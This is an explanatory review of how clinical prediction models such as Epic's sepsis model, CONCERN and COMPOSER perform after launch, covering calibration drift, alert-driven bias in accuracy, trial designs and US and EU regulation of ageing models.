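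The fall in AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47 probably overstates how much Epic's model depended on clinicians' actions, because an earlier cut-off also leaves less information for prediction. A typical patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and drug orders on record at the first sign of treatment and 79 on meeting the sepsis definition. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. The difference of 0.06 is a rough estimate of how much Epic's model depended on clinicians' actions.

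Using each patient's highest score also lowers a model's measured performance when the cut-off is early. Patients with sepsis met the definition after a median of 5 hours, while the others stayed for a median of 86 hours and had many more chances to reach a high score. The effect is realistic, since long stays produce more false alarms, but it helps explain how an AUROC can fall below 0.5.

A model that depends on orders is also sensitive to changes in ordering habits, as in the earlier troponin example. Finlayson and colleagues warn that scores can rise artificially when a test is added to an order set, a bundle of orders that a doctor places in one step. Earlier treatment also leaves a model less time to warn doctors, and Kamran and colleagues note that American quality rules encourage hospitals to treat sepsis early.

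### The revised version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a set of decision trees that each hospital trains on its own records. Its training label uses the clinical definition Sepsis-3 instead of billing codes, and Sepsis-3 requires both suspected infection and organ dysfunction. The model's inputs still include drugs given and procedures, so clinicians' decisions can influence the score.

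In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested this version on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, using the scores it produced in daily use. One of the four, Michigan, had resumed alerts from the original model sometime after April 2020 and replaced them with alerts from the new version in late 2024.

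| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, scores before sepsis | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC, scores before the first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis, in hours | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

The new version of Epic's sepsis model performed about as well in use as Epic had reported from its own tests, which gave AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86. It also did better than the original at all four sites, where the original's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Most importantly, counting only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures lowered the new version's AUROC by no more than 0.03. The new version can therefore identify many patients before their doctors show signs of suspecting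 sepsis, which the original could not do in Kamran and colleagues' study.

The results are worse for staff who receive the alerts. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, between three quarters and seven eighths of the flagged patients did not develop sepsis. When a high score counted as correct only if sepsis followed within 12 hours, staff would have had to check 21 to 35 high scores to find one case. The right threshold also varied too much between hospitals for one to copy another's. For example, Michigan would have missed many more cases at Emory's threshold of 37.

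The AUROCs in the table use one score per hospital stay. When Wong and colleagues evaluated each score separately against whether sepsis followed at any later point in the stay, the AUROC was 0.72 at Michigan, 0.79 in Oregon, 0.76 at Emory and 0.83 at MetroHealth. These lower figures are closer to a nurse's task of judging, at a given moment, whether a patient will develop sepsis.

On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues ignored scores from the first hour if a blood count was not yet available, and they excluded patients who developed sepsis during that time because they had no usable score. This exclusion removed 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases, with the largest share at Michigan. A hospital that is slow to run blood counts will therefore benefit less from the model than the AUROC suggests.

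The hours of warning also depend on when sepsis is considered to begin. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and chose when to start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. The median warning at Emory and MetroHealth was shorter than that. However, clinicians may act faster on a written case than on a busy ward, and at all four sites the correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first real order.

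Wong and colleagues studied the period immediately after each launch, which ranged from two months at Emory to about 17 months in Oregon. The revised version initially performed well after local training, but their results do not show how its performance changes over longer periods. The original version also remains relevant. In August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations still used it, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the revised version.

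### Four models after launch

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four models for 18 to 24 months after one large healthcare organisation put them into use. Nobody retrained the models or changed their thresholds during that time. In the table, a calibration slope below 1 again means the predictions are too extreme.

| Model | AUROC before launch | AUROC after month 6 | Slope before launch | Slope in first 6 months | Slope after month 6 |
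|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis within 6 to 12 hours | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Adverse outcome within 30 days of a scan | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

In the two models for acutely ill patients, calibration worsened before ranking did. Their AUROCs fell by only 0.01 in the first six months, while their calibration slopes fell by 0.13. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would have noticed the decline late. The outpatient model ranked patients almost as well throughout. The scan model's AUROC fell more than the others', but its calibration worsened less.

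Kopanitsa also found that the loss of calibration was more strongly associated with missing inputs and data delays than with changes in patients' demographics. In the two acute models, the missing items were mainly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and forms that staff had not yet completed. This agrees with the Michigan infection study, where problems with the live data also weakened the model's ranking of patients.

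Missing data and miscalibration increased over the same months, but other gradual changes could have produced the same pattern, so the associations do not establish the cause. The study does not name the four models, so outsiders cannot check whether something else, such as a new form or treatment protocol, was introduced at the same time.

Staff acting on the models' predictions is another possible cause. The acute models, which prompted staff to act within hours, had the largest falls in calibration slope. If staff prevented some of the predicted events, the patients with the highest scores would have had fewer events than predicted, which lowers the slope. Kopanitsa acknowledges that alerts can alter the outcomes used to judge them. The share of patients with the outcome barely changed, staying between 8.7% and 9.1% for the intensive care model, so large-scale prevention seems unlikely.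 But these figures are not enough to distinguish a small benefit from a decline in the model.

### Accuracy after alerts change care

Once clinicians respond to alerts, a model's measured accuracy differs from what it would have been without the alerts. In the earlier fast-breathing example, successful prevention made a model look worse. With sepsis, alerts can also make a model look better, because the sepsis label depends partly on what doctors order.

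Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis if organ dysfunction occurred around the time of a suspected infection, which they defined as a culture of blood or another body fluid together with at least two doses of antibiotics. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 20 of whom would meet this definition if nobody saw the alerts. The model's positive predictive value is then 20%. With the alerts on, early treatment prevents organ dysfunction in 5 of the 20. The alerts also lead doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for 10 other flagged patients whose kidneys are failing because of dehydration, and who now count as sepsis cases. The hospital therefore records 25 cases, and the measured value is 25%. It would have been 15% if the alerts had only prevented cases, and 30% if they had only added them.

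Wong and colleagues acknowledge that changes in ordering may have inflated the revised version's accuracy. They give two reasons to think the effect was small: sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels, and the new alerts replaced old ones without other changes to the workflow. Both reasons suggest that switching versions changed little, but the original model was already sending alerts when the hospitals recorded the historical rates, so neither reason shows how much alerts in general affect the figures. Sepsis rates could also have stayed stable if alerts prevented some cases and added a similar number.

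The evidence against the original version is firmer on this point. Alerts were also possible during Kamran and colleagues' study, but they note that the 2021 validation excluded admissions in which staff could have received alerts and found almost the same AUROC before sepsis (0.63, against 0.62 in their own study). Successful alerts therefore do not explain the original model's poor result.

Ötles and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians, but this is much easier before a hospital relies on a model. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently at the same time, but could not because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. After launch, a hospital can learn what would have happened without the alerts only if some comparable patients do not get them.

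## Trials and before-and-after studies of patients' outcomes

An accurate alert helps a patient only if it leads someone to give better care than the patient would have received anyway. The commentary *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems* notes that few models have progressed beyond tests on past records, and even fewer have shown a meaningful benefit in randomised trials.

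### Randomised trials

The strongest evidence comes from a year-long trial of CONCERN, an early warning system that updates hospital patients' risk scores every hour. Researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two American health systems to use CONCERN or continue usual care. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 0.55% of patients in the CONCERN units died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the other units, or one fewer death per 250 patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%* reports that the trial covered 60,893 hospital stays and that patients in the CONCERN units had a 35.6% lower risk of death, 11.2% shorter stays and a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis. The raw death rate was 42% lower in the CONCERN units, so the 35.6% figure is presumably adjusted for differences between the two groups of patients.

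CONCERN depends on clinical practice more explicitly than any other model in this literature. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that nurses check more often on patients they are worried about, and that the model uses the frequency and timing of those checks. The rest of the team therefore learns from the model about nurses' suspicions they might otherwise have missed.

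A fall of more than a third is large for a system that only displays a score, and the sample is smaller than it looks. Randomising individual patients would have been simpler, but a nurse who sees one patient's score may start to treat the next patient differently. A cluster randomised trial, which assigns whole units, avoids this problem. But patients on the same unit share staff and habits, so each extra patient adds less information. The usual correction divides the number of patients by

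$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where *m* is the average number of patients per unit and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of patients on the same unit. Here *m* is about 823. If ρ were 0.001, the trial would be worth about 33,000 individually randomised patients. If it were 0.01, the trial would be worth only about 6,600. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2021), in *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, published the trial's protocol more than three years before its results. A second trial in other hospitals would still be valuable.

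*A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026) tested a different system, which used continuous heart and breathing data from cardiology patients and showed staff on screens how each patient's risk was changing. The protocol, *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)*, argued that simply paying more attention to patients who may be deteriorating would allow earlier treatment. Staff also received training, but patients in beds with the display did no better than the others.

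The trial could have missed a real benefit, because clinicians moved 11% of the patients into or out of the display beds. Keim-Malpass and colleagues excluded these patients from the analysis and reported that sicker patients tended to be moved to beds with displays. Suppose that 50 patients in each group would deteriorate without the displays, and that the displays prevent 10 of those events. If clinicians also move 10 of the 50 out of the ordinary beds, and the analysis excludes them, both groups have 40 events and the analysis shows no benefit. The displays may also have had no effect, and the results are consistent with either explanation.

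The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller, single-centre trial with 598 emergency patients who had sepsis. In one group, staff saw a warning from a model and a pharmacist received an automatic message. These patients got antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours in the other group, and spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) identifies the model as Epic's sepsis model. The result is surprising because the original version of that model ranked patients poorly in Michigan. A model with a low AUROC may therefore still help if its alerts reach someone who can act on them. The trial tested the warning and the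 message together, so the pharmacist's involvement may explain much of the gain.

The trial *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) tested alerts from a model that estimates the risk of death from a recording of the heart's electrical activity. It included 15,965 patients and met its main goal of reducing deaths. Among patients with high-risk recordings, 0.2% of the alert group died of heart disease, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The confidence interval for the hazard ratio ran from 0.01 to 0.56, so the size of that reduction is very uncertain. High-risk patients in the alert group also received more intensive care. Taj and colleagues caution that the effect on mortality was concentrated in the high-risk group, but a working alert should have its effect there, since the alerts concerned those patients.

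Taj and colleagues found nine studies of AI systems in general medical care, not including the CONCERN trial. The care patients received improved consistently, for example by giving them antibiotics sooner. Four of the nine studies reported fewer deaths, but three of those four were not randomised.

### Staggered rollouts

Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016) warn in *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system* that other events at the same time can strongly distort the results of before-and-after studies. If a hospital hires more nurses in the month it turns on an alert, a comparison of the two periods includes the effect of the extra nurses in the alert's measured effect.

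Introducing the alert at different hospitals on different dates helps to separate its effect from that of other changes in care. Suppose that the alert does nothing, but care is improving everywhere, so that the death rate among high-risk patients falls from 12% to 11% to 10% over three quarters. Hospital A starts using the alert in the second quarter and hospital B in the third. A before-and-after study at either hospital would find a benefit, because deaths fall after the alert starts. But comparing the hospitals in the second quarter, when only hospital A has the alert, shows no benefit, because both have a death rate of 11%.

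The American health system Kaiser Permanente introduced its Advance Alert Monitor at 19 hospitals in this way. The model estimates each patient's risk of deterioration every hour from data that include laboratory results and records of other illnesses, and nurses working remotely review the scores. In *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, Escobar and colleagues (2020) analysed 43,949 hospital stays in which the patient's score reached the alert threshold, comparing hospitals that had the system with hospitals still waiting for it. Taj and colleagues report that the risk of death within 30 days of an alert was 16% lower with the system (adjusted relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90), which amounted to three deaths avoided per 1,000 eligible patients.

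This is probably the best non-randomised evidence for any deterioration alert, because the hospitals without the system provide a comparison from the same years. The main weakness is that the rollout order was not random. If the better-organised hospitals received the system first, their organisation could explain some of the difference. Adjustment can correct for this only as far as hospital organisation is recorded.

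A stepped-wedge trial removes that weakness by randomizing the order in which hospitals get the alert. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan for one in South Korea. Some of its authors work for VUNO, a Seoul company. The design suits hospitals that are unwilling to go without an alert permanently, since all of them eventually get it.

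### Before and after in San Diego

COMPOSER is a neural network that predicts sepsis within the next four hours. When a patient's data differ too much from the training data, it returns "indeterminate" instead of a score, which is meant to reduce false alarms. The University of California San Diego turned on COMPOSER's alerts in two emergency departments in December 2022. Nurses received an average of 1.65 alerts each per month and decided whether to contact a doctor.

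Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 sepsis patients from the 705 days before the launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after it. They fitted a statistical model to the earlier period and used it to estimate what would have happened after the launch without the alerts.

| Outcome | Before | Expected without alerts | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Received the full set of recommended sepsis care | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |
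| Went to intensive care | 32.6% | 32.5% | 31.8% |

The reported benefit of 1.9 percentage points, or 22 lives, is the difference between the expected and actual death rates. The death rate fell by only 0.8 points from the earlier period, or about nine lives. More than half of the benefit therefore depends on the statistical model's forecast that deaths would otherwise have risen. A rise is plausible because the later period ran from December to April, and patients with sepsis do worse in winter. But the earlier data included only two winters, both during the pandemic, which is a weak basis for the forecast even though the analysis adjusted for covid-19 infection.

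The study's definition of sepsis also makes the result harder to interpret. Patients counted only if staff had drawn a blood culture and given at least four days of antibiotics, and an alert can prompt both. The departments recorded 7.2 sepsis patients a day before the launch and 7.9 afterwards, or about 110 more in total than the old rate would have produced. If the alerts had added 110 mild cases with a 2% death rate, and everyone else had continued to die at the old rate of 10.3%, the overall death rate would have fallen to the observed 9.5% without the alerts saving any lives. The severity of organ failure and the lactate results were similar in the two periods, which makes this explanation less likely, and winter may have brought more real cases. A study of all emergency patients, with or without sepsis, would have avoided the problem.

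The fall in deaths was significant at only one of the two hospitals. Both had introduced COMPOSER, so neither could serve as a comparison. Boussina and colleagues also did not study harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics. They acknowledge that a new alert may raise awareness at first and then lose its effect, and their follow-up lasted less than five months.

A larger study, of 23,132 patients, had a similar result with Epic's Deterioration Index, a general warning score. Perry (2026), in *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*, reports that deaths among high-risk patients at 11 hospitals fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The odds of death fell by about 24% before adjustment for risk and by 18% after it, so part of the improvement came from patients being less sick to begin with. Adjustment may not have removed all of this effect.

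### An infection model that changed prescribing but not infections

The *C. difficile* model is the clearest example of one of the five approaches from the 2017 list being used in a study of patients' outcomes. *Guiding Clostridioides difficile Infection Prevention Efforts in a Hospital Setting With AI* (Tang, Shepard and colleagues, 2025) used a version built for the University of Michigan's hospital, with the changing weights that Wiens and colleagues had introduced. Wiens is also the new study's senior author.

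When a patient's score crossed the threshold, an alert on ten units prompted the doctor to order a door sign telling everyone to wash their hands with soap, because hand sanitiser does not kill the bacterium's spores. A second alert suggested stopping unnecessary antibiotics and acid-suppressing drugs. Throughout the hospital, pharmacists saw a high-risk flag in the list they already used for reviewing drugs, and doctors on the research team reviewed the records of the patients at highest risk.

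The researchers compared 39,046 hospital stays in the year before the rollout with 40,515 in 2023. The unadjusted infection rate rose from 5.0 to 5.7 per 10,000 patient-days, but the earlier year included many more covid-19 patients. After the researchers matched the two groups on such differences, the rates were 5.76 before the rollout and 5.65 afterwards, a difference that chance could easily explain. The conclusion that infections stayed level therefore depends on the matching.

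The result also does not rule out a modest benefit. The alert threshold was expected to catch 31% of infections. If the precautions prevented 30% of those, total infections would fall by about 9%, or 0.5 per 10,000 patient-days. The confidence interval for the actual change includes a fall of that size, since it runs from a fall of 1.43 to a rise of 1.18. Tang and colleagues had expected a 95% chance of detecting an effect if the precautions were at least 30% effective, which is hard to reconcile with an interval this wide.

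Use of piperacillin-tazobactam, an antibiotic that can make patients more vulnerable to the infection, fell from 59.2 to 49.6 days of treatment per 1,000 patient-days. Use of two other such antibiotics also fell. Piperacillin-tazobactam use fell by 16.8% among high-risk patients but did not change significantly among low-risk patients. This difference suggests that the model contributed, although the hospital had other programmes to reduce antibiotic use at the time.

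Interviews help explain the different results for handwashing and prescribing. Of 17 doctors and other practitioners interviewed, 6 tended to ignore the alerts and 10 could not remember their content. The hand-hygiene alert worked only if a doctor ordered the sign, a nurse put it up and everyone entering the room obeyed it, so a more accurate model would not have fixed the handwashing problem. All seven pharmacists interviewed had contacted care teams because of the flag, which fitted into work they already did.

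Tang and colleagues did not randomise patients or wards, and doing either would have made the effect harder to measure. Preventing an infection in one patient protects others, including those in the control group. Staff and patients also move between wards, so the new habits would have spread to the control wards. Randomising whole hospitals would solve both problems, but it requires many hospitals that can run the same model.

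### Prompt and delayed responses to alerts

Saria, who co-wrote the 2017 warning about treatment policies, helped develop the sepsis alert TREWS at Johns Hopkins and has a commercial interest in it. In *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (2022), Adams, Henry and colleagues followed its use at five hospitals, where it monitored 590,736 patients. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis, they compared those whose alert a clinician had confirmed within three hours with the rest. After adjustment for severity and other differences, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower in the first group. These patients also had less organ failure and shorter stays.

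This comparison does not show what would have happened without TREWS, because every patient in it had an alert. It also groups patients by how their clinicians responded, and clinicians do not respond at random. Suppose 600 patients have typical sepsis, with a 10% risk of death, and 400 have a confusing mix of illnesses, with a 20% risk. Clinicians promptly confirm the alert for 480 of the typical cases and 120 of the confusing ones. Even if prompt confirmation has no effect on survival, 12% of the patients who receive it die, compared with 17% of the others.

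Adjustment removes this gap only if the confusing cases can be identified from the record. Staffing could have a similar effect, since a nurse with too many patients may be late in responding to the alert and in giving other care. If clinicians instead respond fastest to patients who are visibly dying, the bias reverses and a prompt response will look harmful.

The companion paper *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* provides better evidence that clinicians used TREWS. They entered an evaluation for 89% of 31,591 alerts, 73% of them within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. This engagement is unusually high, but it does not show that patients benefited. Scientific American nevertheless called the work a trial whose results suggested that TREWS had reduced mortality.

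A Korean study shows the same weakness more clearly. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026) followed 2,906 ward patients who had set off an alert. Staff reassessed or treated 1,409 of them within 24 hours. About 15 of these patients (1.06%) had a cardiac arrest, compared with about 31 of the other 1,497 (2.07%). A patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before staff had responded, could be counted in the second group, which is a form of immortal time bias. With so few arrests, a few such cases could account for much of the difference.

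Boussina and colleagues made a similar comparison within the San Diego study. For an 80-year-old man with a particular combination of illnesses, they estimated that he would receive antibiotics 7.7 hours after arrival if the nurse said she would tell the doctor immediately, and 14.5 hours after arrival if she suspected no infection. But a patient who looks infected to a nurse would probably have received antibiotics sooner anyway.

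Random assignment avoids this problem as long as researchers analyse every patient in the assigned group, including those whose alerts staff ignored. A hospital that cannot randomise can sometimes compare patients just above and just below the alert threshold instead. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), a Stanford study of Epic's Deterioration Index, used this approach, called regression discontinuity. Staff received an alert once a patient's score reached 65 out of 100. Patients who score 64 and 66 should be nearly the same apart from the alert, so a sudden change in outcomes at 65 is probably due to the alert. The method applies only to patients near the threshold, so it cannot show whether alerts help patients who score 90.

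### How a model fitted to usual care can save lives

Whether a model's dependence on past practice is dangerous depends largely on what clinicians do with the score. The outcome studies can therefore be consistent with the argument about treatment policies, even though CONCERN's inputs record nurses' habits and fewer patients died on the units that used it.

An alert that adds care does not need to estimate untreated risk. A high risk under usual care means that similar patients often did badly despite the care they received, so it is sensible to offer them an extra nurse visit. In the asthma example, patients with asthma get a low score because 95% of them already go to intensive care. They will still go there if nurses use the scores only to choose whom to visit in addition to existing care. The low score becomes dangerous if a doctor uses it to withhold intensive care, because the score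 is low only when patients receive that care.

Mistakes also do less harm when the response to an alert is an examination. A false alarm takes up a nurse's time, but the nurse can see that the patient is well before anyone starts a treatment. The model only has to direct attention better than the ward's existing routine does. It can do this even with poorly calibrated probabilities, if it ranks patients usefully and the threshold produces a manageable number of alerts.

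Alerts seem to lead to more care. In a non-randomised study of 2,740 patients on four units, Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* reports that clinicians were 43% more likely to escalate care when the team received alerts, and that patients whose teams received alerts were less likely to die. Liu, a clinician commenting on the CONCERN trial, advises hospitals to increase their intensive care capacity before adopting the system. In a hospital with no spare beds, giving the next bed to a patient with a high score can delay care for another patient.

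The case for these models is therefore strongest for alerts that lead to extra attention in hospitals with the staff to provide it, a use that the CONCERN and Kaiser results support. None of the studies described here tested using a low score to send a patient home or cancel a treatment, so they do not support those uses.

### When care changes after a trial

A trial measures the combined effect of a model and the care given at the time. CONCERN works because nurses check more often on patients they are worried about. If a hospital introduced fixed hourly checks for everyone, or replaced many checks with wearable sensors, the frequency of checks would no longer reflect nurses' worry. Staff shortages could have a similar effect by preventing the extra checks. A high score may also lead nurses to check more often, which may raise the next score.

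A model can also stop helping while its accuracy stays the same. In the single-centre trial of Epic's sepsis model, patients in the alert group received antibiotics 0.7 hours sooner. If the hospital later adopted a protocol that got antibiotics to all such patients within two hours, the model might still rank patients just as well, but its alerts would do little to speed up treatment.

Boussina and colleagues check COMPOSER's sensitivity and positive predictive value every two weeks. Its performance had not fallen enough to require retraining when they published. These checks can detect a loss of accuracy, but to learn whether the alerts still prevent deaths, the hospital would again need a comparable group of patients without them. After a trial like CONCERN's, clinicians may be reluctant to withhold an alert that appeared to prevent deaths, even if care has since changed so much that its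 current effect is unknown.

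## What hospitals and regulators do about ageing models

Most American hospitals that use predictive models report testing them on their own patients, but far fewer monitor most of their models after launch. In the United States and the European Union, the main legal duties begin when a company changes its software, although a model often ages because a hospital has changed its care.

### What the hospital surveys show

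The best national figures come from a yearly American Hospital Association survey, which goes to the person who knows most about each hospital's information technology. Among non-federal acute care hospitals, 58% responded in 2023 and 51% in 2024. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* compares the results from the two years. It comes from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal agency that runs the certification programme for health-record software.

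| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals that use predictive models in their record system | 66% | 71% |
| Of those, tested any models for accuracy on local data | 80% | 82% |
| Tested most or all models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested any models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Tested most or all models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Evaluated or monitored any models after launch | not asked | 79% |
| Evaluated or monitored most or all models after launch | not asked | 58% |

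*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports lower figures from the 2023 survey, 61% for accuracy and 44% for bias. It probably counts only hospitals that had tested most or all of their models, since ONC's figures counted that way are nearly the same.

The survey's broad definition of a predictive model includes older severity scores such as APACHE IV and programs that predict missed appointments. In 2024, 92% of the hospitals with models used them to predict inpatients' risks, 87% to find high-risk outpatients and 45% to recommend treatments. Billing was the fastest-growing use, rising from 36% to 61% in a year.

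The answers probably make monitoring look more thorough than it is. The question about accuracy lists sensitivity and specificity as examples but not calibration, and a hospital that tested a model once, years ago, could truthfully answer yes. A single check after launch also counts as "evaluation or monitoring". Among respondents, 15% did not know whether their hospital evaluated accuracy, and 18% did not know whether it did any evaluation or monitoring after launch. Only about 3% reported that their hospital did neither check on any model. ONC weighted the answers to correct for differences in size, region and other characteristics between hospitals that responded and those that did not, but hospitals that pay more attention to their models may have been more willing to respond.

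Independent hospitals use, test and monitor predictive models less than hospitals that belong to a larger system. In 2024, 37% of independent hospitals used them, compared with 86% of system members. Among hospitals with predictive models, 41% of independent hospitals had tested most or all of their models for accuracy, compared with 76% of system members, and 38% had monitored most or all of them after launch, compared with 62%. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that local testing was more common at hospitals that built their own models than at those that used models from their health record vendor. Vendor models are the most common kind, and 80% of hospitals with predictive models have at least one.

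### When the FDA treats a model as a medical device

Suppose a hospital buys a sepsis score from its health records vendor and later adopts a protocol for giving antibiotics within an hour of first suspecting infection. Fewer patients then develop organ failure, so the score starts to overestimate risk, and the vendor refits it on records from after the change. The vendor's regulatory duties depend first on whether the score is a medical device.

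American law excludes some decision support software from the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the Food and Drug Administration's guidance on the exclusion, lists four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns from monitoring equipment.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, individual test results and clinical guidelines.
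3. It supports a health professional's decision and does not issue a specific diagnosis or instruction.
4. It lets the professional review the basis of a recommendation, so that he or she does not rely mainly on the software.

Under FDA guidance, a sepsis alert is a device because it gives a specific output and supports an urgent decision, leaving too little time to review the reasons for the alert. Software that checks hourly oxygen and heart rate readings for deterioration is also a device, and the FDA regards a series of such readings as a pattern.

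The FDA regulates models that predict longer-term risk less strictly than those that predict immediate risk. It does not intend to enforce device requirements for a program that estimates the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it does regulate the same program if the prediction covers the next 24 hours. Likewise, it does not intend to enforce these requirements for a model that predicts death within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant, but it regulates one that uses near real-time measurements to predict death in hospital and prompt immediate care.

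The guidance gives examples like these but no general time limit, so some models are hard to classify. The *C. difficile* model often flags patients a week before a positive test, which leaves time for review. But a doctor could hardly review the basis of a score that combines hundreds or thousands of features, so the model might still fail the fourth condition.

The guidance is not binding, and it has changed twice in four years. The 2022 version classed sepsis alerts as devices, four years after Epic released its first sepsis model. Epstein Becker Green's *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in Software to Predict Risk of Sepsis, Stroke* describes their earlier status as a grey area. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed other parts of the guidance but kept sepsis alerts classed as devices. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the FDA did not ask for public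 comment, which is unusual for changes of this size.

### Updating a device without a new application

The maker of a cleared device normally has to apply to the FDA again before releasing a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan, which Congress added to device law in December 2022, lets the maker get approval for certain changes in advance. The plan has three parts:

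- **Planned changes.** For example, the maker might plan to refit the weights every year on recent records, using the same features.
- **Protocol.** This sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests the new version must pass, and how the maker will release it and inform users.
- **Impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

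Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release any update that follows it without a new application. The maker could refit the sepsis score this way if the plan included refitting and the new version passed the tests, but could not add a feature that the plan did not mention, such as the time since the first antibiotic. A plan can also allow versions to differ between hospitals. This matters for models like Epic's revised one, which each hospital trains on its own records.

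The protection depends on the tests in the plan. A plan that required only good AUROC and calibration on recent records could let through a harmful update like the one in the earlier ECMO example. A safer plan would also state what treatment the predicted risk assumes and how the maker will handle records that the model's own alerts have altered.

### The end of model cards in US health records

A separate set of rules covers certified health-record software, which hospitals need for some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, a vendor that supplies a predictive tool with this software has had to disclose 31 items about the tool, in a list often called a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on a medical AI blog, says these include who built the tool, the data it learned from, its test performance, and the plans for maintaining and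 monitoring it. Vendors also had to manage the tools' risks.

Both duties are about to end. ONC finalised a deregulatory rule called HTI-5 in October 2026, and the rule's main effective date is 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule will save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule, which also removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The EHR Association (2026), the record vendors' trade group, broadly welcomed the rule.

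Nonalgorithmic reports that most public comments opposed dropping the cards, some on the grounds that the cards' real readers are the hospital staff who buy and oversee software. This objection is good because a committee needs a list of training data to judge whether the patients in the data received the same kind of care as the hospital's own, even though a nurse has no use for the list at the bedside. Whether the cards improved monitoring is unknown, because the latest survey ended in September 2024, before vendors had to provide them.

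Nonalgorithmic also argues that no federal requirement will now make developers monitor how a predictive tool performs after launch. That claim is too broad, because makers of tools that are medical devices must investigate complaints and report deaths and serious injuries. It is more accurate for models outside device law. Hospitals can still use their contracts to demand the 31 items, and Nonalgorithmic recommends demanding them again with every update, but a small hospital has little bargaining power with a large vendor.

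### European device law and the AI Act

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, covers software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. A notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices, must approve such software, and the requirements are stricter if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. The maker must keep collecting evidence on performance after sale, and the notified body must approve changes that could affect safety or performance. Hospitals that build models only for their own use are exempt from most of these requirements, but they must review their experience with the model and correct any problems.

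The EU has postponed the regulation's full effect for older products. Software approved under the previous law can stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on its risk class, as long as the maker does not significantly change its design or purpose.

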